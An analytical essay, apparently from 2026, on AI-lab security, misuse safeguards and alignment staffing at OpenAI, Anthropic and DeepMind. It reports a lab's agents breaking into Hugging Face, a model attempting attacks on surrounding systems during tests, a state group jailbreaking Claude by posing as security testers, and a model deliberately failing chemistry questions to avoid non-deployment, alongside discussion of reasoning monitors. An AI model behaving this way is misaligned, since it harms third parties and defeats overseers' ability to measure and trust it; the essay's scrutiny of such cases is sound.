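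The largest change came in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and an outside security firm had broken into OpenAI. Those two breaches explain the timing better than any appointment does, since Nakasone had already been on the board for more than two years.

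AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI never says which kinds of attacker it can stop, which makes its security claims hard to check. Anthropic at least says publicly which kinds it doesn't claim to stop, so critics can challenge those exclusions.

### Break-ins, leaks and a hidden microphone

Some OpenAI employees were worried about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily. In 2023 an outsider hacked into the company and took details of its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only internal Slack channels open to the whole company.

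That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the hack. Aschenbrenner was not a former spy, and when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over alleged leaks, he was working on its project to align very capable future systems, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. OpenAI had also advertised for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January 2024, five months before Nakasone's appointment. So an alignment researcher recognized the danger of espionage, and the company began to act on insider risk, before a general joined the board.

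OpenAI still kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their jobs. The repository's size and disorder may have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that the repository holds neither all of its code nor the model weights. Even so, RAND includes limiting people to the access they need in SL1, the security level meant to stop amateurs. OpenAI may have protected its weights to a much higher standard than its other secrets.

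In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI tested OpenAI's defences with the help of an Anthropic model. They broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, used them to reach some internal systems, including the shared code repository, and then told OpenAI. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), an article in The New York Times, reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, that he later apologised, and that OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI told Reuters that it had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

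Three people with a commercial AI model are a weaker threat than a foreign intelligence service. They may have been unusually skilled, but their success suggests that OpenAI's ordinary systems fall short of SL3 protection.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Reuters reported that the engineer had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that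 a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

The engineer is charged with recording conversations, not with spying for a foreign state, and no court has yet tested the charge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) notes that his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

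The case counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because its staff found the recorder about two days after someone installed it. Corporate security departments do this sort of work, and Aristedes Mahairas, the former FBI official, had become head of OpenAI's a year earlier. The Justice Department credits only "OpenAI personnel", but if Mahairas's team found the recorder, this is probably the clearest example of a former official's department catching a suspected spy at a lab.

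Anthropic has had its own failures. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data included some business contact information for customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic described less serious material than Cathedral did, but the two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because Anthropic said only what the data "included". Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters.

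Earlier that year, Anthropic had exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model through a misconfigured website system, and had mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats these lapses as signs of poor basic security. They also show the limits of a standard like ASL-3, which concentrates on protecting the weights, because people who get into a model through someone else's account can use it without copying the weights.

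### Stolen weights and stolen knowledge

No one has reported that any of these intruders stole a model's weights. That counts in the labs' favour, particularly since RAND could already name at least one earlier case in which a leading model's weights had leaked permanently. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND notes that most state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears of most of the serious ones. The security firms that broke into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 announced it, but a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet.

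The labs' other secrets may matter nearly as much. A rival that learns how a lab trains its models can also use the method for its own next model, whereas stolen weights provide only the lab's current one. Methods are also harder to guard, according to a later RAND report on protecting them, because a lab can keep its weights in a few places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Thiergart points out that an important method may be only a few lines long. Limiting how fast data leaves the building does not stop someone from taking a few lines of code.

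In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged when they charged him in 2024 that he had uploaded more than 500 files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, and that he had got a colleague to scan his badge so that he seemed to be at the office. The files described the building blocks of Google's data centres for training AI.

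A lab whose weights or secrets are stolen can lose the lead that gives it time for alignment work, and the labs have a poor record of preventing this. They have protected their weights best, but ordinary employees and moderately skilled intruders can still get much of what a competitor would need to catch up.

### Who decides on security at OpenAI

OpenAI employees told the Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Sam Altman was not closely involved. Reuters reported that Sottiaux has since taken charge of an internal effort to secure OpenAI's systems.

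None of the three appears to be a national security veteran. Brockman is a co-founder who came from the software industry. Stuckey joined OpenAI in October 2024 from Palantir, a private-sector company that sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. Reuters describes Sottiaux as an executive who oversees product development, and neither Reuters nor the Times mentions a government career for any of them. A product executive had the authority to move a quarter of the production engineers to security, while a former general on the board could only have asked for the move.

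Employees mostly blamed management's priorities rather than ignorance. After meeting with leaders, some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Times reported that two employees who had asked for closer monitoring of model tests received a similar answer. OpenAI disputes the general picture. It says that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job".

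If the employees are right, OpenAI needed someone with the power to slow the company down more than it needed another expert on Chinese hackers. Nakasone has some of that power through the Safety and Security Committee, but his presence did not prevent the failures of 2026. Neither report mentions him using that power on any of these problems, though a newspaper might not learn what a director argued in a closed meeting.

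### What secrecy costs internal scrutiny

The obvious remedy for an open code store is to divide a lab into compartments, as intelligence agencies do, so that each employee sees only what their job requires. Thiergart wants much stronger security but thinks the extreme version used in American insider-threat programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind. Some thought a lab could not keep its weights secure without cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

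Compartmentalization would seriously hinder alignment researchers. A researcher who wants to know why a model cheats on its tasks may need the model itself, its training data, the code that rewarded it and a record of what it did. In a compartmented lab, four different teams might control those four things. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting many people work with a model through software that makes the weights difficult to copy. This would probably be enough for most experiments, but it would not help a researcher who needs to read another team's documents, or an employee who suspects that managers have ignored a warning and wants to prove it.

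Secrecy rules can also give a company a reason to remove critics. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) recounts how, in June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained of restrictive agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and asked for better protection for whistleblowers. The group went public about a week before Nakasone's appointment, so he can hardly have created the culture they described.

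The dispute returned in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI had allowed METR to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property and called the firings pretextual.

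OpenAI denied this, saying it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' public letter and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. No published account describes a veteran taking part in the decision to fire them.

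The firings could do harm even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had kept within "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Employees who can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators are safe will probably have fewer of them, so the evaluators will learn less about the models.

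American intelligence agencies have inspectors general who examine secret programs closed to most employees, and the law sets out how staff can take complaints involving secret information to them or to Congress. A national security veteran who brought this kind of oversight to a lab, along with security measures, would directly help alignment researchers. OpenAI already has a committee that could receive such complaints. In October 2026, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but it has not yet said which records they will see or what employees may tell them.

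## Have the labs become more rigorous about cyber and biological misuse?

To keep customers from getting a model's help with a weapon, which securing model weights doesn't prevent, the labs rely on their safety frameworks. These frameworks specify the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic now apply them more strictly than they did in 2024. But most of the veterans were appointed after the frameworks were adopted, and in the best-documented case of security expertise shaping a product, the expertise came from a government agency.

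### How a misuse threshold works

A lab first defines a capability it considers dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, puts a model at the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) explains that this means help with known biological or chemical threats. The lab then tests each new model to decide whether it has reached the level. If it has, the lab must add certain safeguards before release.

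Testing is the hardest part, because nobody can ethically find out whether a novice with a chatbot could make a pathogen. Researchers use substitute tasks, but even good ones leave the AI labs unsure whether a novice could succeed. Earlier experiments had mostly tested people on written tasks. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, planned an experiment with OpenAI in which experts would carry out harmless laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o.

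In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry and activated the required safeguards, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product met the definition. It later did the same with GPT-5. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 that May. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI's decision and its use of outside testers.

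Declaring a level early is cautious, but it means that a declared level does not prove a model can do what the definition describes.

### What changed when models reached a level

The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that label content as harmful or harmless) on what passes through, and looks for abuse afterwards so it can act against those responsible.

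The next level, Critical, is much more demanding. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it declared Astra its first Critical model.

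The evidence was stronger for cyber than for biology. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

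OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It first opened the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it considers high-risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company isolated the model more strictly internally and encrypted saved copies of it.

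Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by nearly four-fifths, to 8.5%. OpenAI adds classifiers to catch the attempts that get past the model. If a classifier caught 90% of those, fewer than 1% of all attempts would succeed. But this assumes that the two defences fail independently, and a skilled attacker would look for a request that defeats both.

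A threshold like OpenAI's Critical level mostly determines who may use a capability and under what supervision. OpenAI still released Astra two days after declaring that it had reached that level. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity and has begun to fix.

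OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review such decisions and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Nakasone sits on that committee and knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone in the industry, so he should matter most in a decision about a Critical cyber model. But OpenAI did not say in its announcements about Astra what the committee asked for or whether it changed anything.

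Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its main protections against such misuse date from its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that check afterwards for attempts to get round the first set. It exempts some users from the blocking, presumably because legitimate biologists need answers that the classifiers would stop. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, tricks that get detailed answers to most questions in a field rather than just one.

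Serving government officials imposed the harshest restriction of 2026, and no former official is known to have brought about a comparable one from inside a lab. According to TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*, the US government imposed an export control on 12 June that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access and let the government vet its partners one by one.

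### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is an unusually detailed example of how security expertise can enter a product. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists tried to get the model to reveal dangerous information, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not publish the results.

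After about a year, the NNSA and Anthropic began turning what the agency had learned into a safeguard. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's staff then built a classifier from the list. They couldn't test it on users' conversations without giving the government private data, so they generated artificial conversations from examples the agency supplied. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier.

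In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed dangerous prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts, which would make only about 80 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

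This matters because dangerous conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous. A classifier with the reported detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 999 harmless ones. The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

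Two former heads of the NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, sit on Anthropic's advisory council, but the dates make it hard to credit the council for the classifier or the testing. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025 and the council six days later, and the testing had begun 16 months earlier. Hruby was still running the NNSA when the testing began, so she may well deserve some credit for it, but as a government official. The partnership may even have helped Anthropic recruit her.

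Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, was at the White House when the testing began. He may have helped with the later stages, and he promoted the result. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said he hoped other labs would adopt similar safeguards.

There is little sign that they have. Anthropic offered its method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily use the tool. Five months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) linked to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard but did not name a lab that had copied it. Other labs might not hurry to do so because, according to the paper, someone who wants a nuclear device mainly lacks the material, not the knowledge, so better protection of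 nuclear sites may do more good than changes to AI models. That is a fair point about priorities, but the paper covers theft and sabotage at civilian sites and deliberately excludes weapons design.

According to the same paper, companies need help with nuclear risks because much of what they would need to know to design a realistic test is secret. Hiring a veteran only partly solves this, because former officials remain bound by secrecy. Hruby could tell Anthropic whom to call and what to ask, but only the agency could decide to write down its warning signs in a form that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to read.

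### Investigating state-linked misuse

Labs apply thresholds and classifiers to everyone who uses a model, but they also investigate particular groups. These investigations are the part of their misuse work that most resembles what intelligence officers do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to help spy on about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The group got past Claude's refusals partly by presenting its work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days it traced and banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its conclusions.

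Former intelligence officers would be well suited to this, since investigators have to connect accounts, judge who is behind them and decide whom to tell. But Anthropic described the investigation as its own threat intelligence work and gave no part in it to the advisory council, which was about three weeks old when the investigation began. Some of the investigators may have come from government, but Anthropic did not say so.

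OpenAI was doing similar work before Nakasone joined its board in June 2024. That February, it announced with Microsoft that it had closed accounts used by five state-linked groups. The work has probably grown since. When it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to *distil* its models, which means training a rival model on their answers. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that distillation is especially hard to detect among customers who use a model heavily.

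Chhabra's contribution on cyber misuse is easier to see in Washington than in Anthropic's products. In the same interview, he described a company demonstration suggesting that an attacker could repeat the 2017 theft of personal records from the credit bureau Equifax for less than fifty cents' worth of computing. An official who doubts that AI matters to security would probably remember that figure, though it took engineers to produce the demonstration.

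### Would the labs have done this anyway?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Both covered cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI's already had levels called High and Critical. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board six months later, and Anthropic formed its council more than a year after that. A critic can reasonably say that the labs are following plans they made without veterans, and that they declared higher levels because their models became more capable.

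This is probably right about the design of the policies, but it leaves open how strictly the labs apply them. OpenAI declared ChatGPT Agent High in biology when it could have waited for firmer evidence. Nakasone had been on the Safety and Security Committee for a year by then and may have argued for caution. But Anthropic made much the same choice two months earlier, before it had a council, so a lab can evidently make that choice without a retired general on its board.

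OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stricter safeguards in 2026 to two events, the break-in by its agents at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself. A company might not credit a director in such a post, but these two events would have alarmed almost any board.

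Critics can also argue that misuse attracts effort because it is easier to measure than misalignment. A lab can count how many of 20 flaws a model exploits, and the NNSA can confirm that a question about weapons is dangerous. No agency has a list of correct answers for checking whether a model has the aims its developers intended, and the model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. Managers who want to show progress will tend to fund work that produces a number, regardless of who sits on the board.

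If so, misuse testing should also spread to labs that have not hired prominent veterans, and there is some evidence that it has. *What we know about US stress tests* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters) reports that the US government already tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and extended the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft in 2026. Government scientists can now bring security expertise to all five companies. The comparison is imperfect because the three added companies may employ veterans too.

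The argument about measurement has limits. Several misuse figures are less reliable than they look, including the public cyber score that OpenAI distrusted and the nuclear test with so few harmless prompts. Labs can also measure some kinds of misaligned behaviour when they have a reason to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra attempted none.

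## Has work on misalignment shrunk since they arrived?

OpenAI has disbanded three teams with safety-sounding names since 2024. Only one of them did much technical research on alignment, though critics often cite all three as proof that alignment work there is in decline. Losing that team was serious, and by one former employee's count OpenAI's long-term safety staff fell by almost half that year. The labs have since kept publishing research on misalignment, and in 2026 OpenAI added new requirements about it. No lab discloses how many people or how much computing power it gives to alignment, so the evidence on whether the work has kept pace is indirect.

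### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but people familiar with the team later told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered this. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

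John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over alignment research and left for Anthropic three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had already left and could not count them himself, but Fortune named eight researchers who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. This is the best-documented absolute fall in alignment staff at a frontier lab, though it began before Nakasone joined the board.

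The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, which is closer to policy than to research on how models behave. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and the rest to other teams. Rosie Campbell, a former team member, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, she said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she was there.

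OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team's name is misleading, and Gizmodo took it for the apparent successor to Superalignment. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams, made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", and called the change routine. The company may have lost some internal advocates for caution, but it lost very little research on misalignment.

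OpenAI made a less well-known change in July 2026 that probably mattered more. It put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The arrangement could help, since researchers who want to change how a model behaves need to be involved during training. It could also leave safety staff reporting to someone whose main job is to finish the next model. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three other departures around the same time, including Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

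In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*). The statement did not mention a head of preparedness. OpenAI had filled that post only in February, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

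If the Financial Times is right, the reorganisation fits poorly with the crowding-out view. The Preparedness team mostly measured cyber and biological dangers, the subjects that veterans are said to favour at alignment's expense. If they did favour those subjects, a board under a general's influence would probably have protected the team.

Many of the people who left OpenAI's safety teams stayed in the field. Leike now leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team, went to work for him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. These moves weakened OpenAI, but much of the work continued elsewhere in the industry.

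### How many people work on safety?

Early in 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs how many people they had working on safety. They would not tell her, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business information from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Olson (2026) published the results on 18 March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them.

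The three labs that replied said the count was too low but offered no better one. Anthropic said it "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to Mint's full reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai had tried to count generously by including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards.

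Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk case that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. If he and Glass.ai were counting the same kind of employee, Google DeepMind and xAI would have only 54 between them. That is hard to believe of DeepMind, so either Glass.ai missed a lot of people or Kolter used a broader definition.

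None of these figures show whether security work has displaced alignment work. Glass.ai counted people who make AI tools secure, protect users' mental health or study alignment, so a lab could replace every alignment researcher with a network engineer without changing its total. Kolter's 200 covers guardrails, capability testing and investigations as well as alignment, so comparing it with Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that alignment staff grew twelvefold.

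Kolter's figure does allow a comparison between safety staff and the rest of the company. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), so about 4.4% of its staff worked on safety. To keep that share at 8,000 employees, it would need about 356 safety staff. If it stayed at 200, the share would fall to 2.5% without anyone being dismissed. Most of the planned hires were for product development, engineering, research and sales, though some of the researchers may work on alignment.

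Figures for Google DeepMind are older. Its AGI Safety & Alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in total. Across the whole field, including universities and nonprofits, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time technical safety workers in 2025, more than the 484 that an earlier model had predicted. This field-wide total is weak evidence about the labs that hired generals.

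A team's headcount can also be a poor guide to its importance. Olson complains that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the long document that sets out how Claude should behave, but she also notes that roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. A small alignment team with good access to models might achieve more than a large one without it.

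### Misalignment in the safety frameworks

A lab's safety framework can oblige managers to do alignment work before they release a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". The last was about loss of control. It covered models that could copy themselves to other computers or do AI research alone, and it had risk levels like the rest. Under the framework, guarding against Critical risk required "dependable evidence" that a model was aligned enough not to begin the most dangerous tasks unless told to.

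The April 2025 revision treated loss of control less strictly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept full tracking for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) as "research categories", for which the company was still developing tests. Only the tracked categories have High and Critical levels, so sandbagging would not have triggered any required safeguards.

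OpenAI's published requirement that a tracked risk be measurable explains the move to the lower list better than the veterans' influence does. Critics of the veterans could point out that Nakasone had been on the safety committee for ten months by then, and that his own subject kept its full status. But OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, and it is hard to imagine a former NSA director arguing for that. The requirement is especially bad for sandbagging because a model that deliberately fails tests makes its abilities harder to measure, so the worse the problem is, the less likely it is to qualify.

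By November 2026 OpenAI had tightened its practice considerably. It was rewriting the framework and putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI now says it requires safety cases and "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training", and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. It also tests how easily its monitors can detect bad intentions from what a model writes while reasoning. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about safety cases still applies, since OpenAI has not given a number for how much misaligned behaviour it would accept. Even so, OpenAI now requires more on alignment than it did in either published version of the framework.

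Google DeepMind's rules have covered more misalignment risks with each revision. The first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, included a warning level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, but it left the problem of deceptive models to the company's alignment research. A revision in February 2025 added two levels for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. DeepMind proposed automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning at the first level, but admitted that it did not yet have a solution for the second, where a model could evade such monitoring. In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before any customer used it.

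| Lab | First version on loss of control | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Tracks autonomy; wants evidence of alignment before Critical risk (2023) | Most of autonomy loses its thresholds (2025); safety cases and evidence of alignment during training (2026) |
| Anthropic | Tests for autonomy; will pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Publishes plans and risk reports; no general pledge to pause (2026) |
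| Google DeepMind | A level for models that sustain copies of themselves (2024) | Levels for undermining human control; safety cases for some internal use (2025) |

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version covered misalignment in more detail. Once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

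Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

Anthropic mainly argued that other companies were not going to stop, so if it alone kept to stricter rules, it would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* replies that this reasoning creates a vicious cycle, because each company that loosens its commitments gives the others a reason to loosen theirs. It adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a robust commitment not to release a model it considers highly dangerous.

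Both arguments have some force. A pause by a company in third place might well do nothing but remove a relatively careful competitor. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead is unlikely to apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's alignment researchers can still tell management that a model is unsafe, but they can no longer argue that the policy obliges the company to stop.

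The old pledge, however, covered all the safeguards Anthropic had promised, including protection of the weights and defences against biological misuse. Veterans therefore lost the same leverage as alignment researchers, so version 3 should not be counted as a victory of security over alignment. Critics themselves say that Anthropic gave competition from other AI companies as its reason.

### Research on models that deceive

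*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known alignment study to involve OpenAI since Nakasone's arrival. It is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, and it concerns *scheming*, or secretly pursuing misaligned goals. The researchers measured *covert actions*, a narrower and more easily observed behavior in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. In one test, the model came across a document saying that OpenAI would not deploy a model that was too good at chemistry, and it got questions wrong on purpose.

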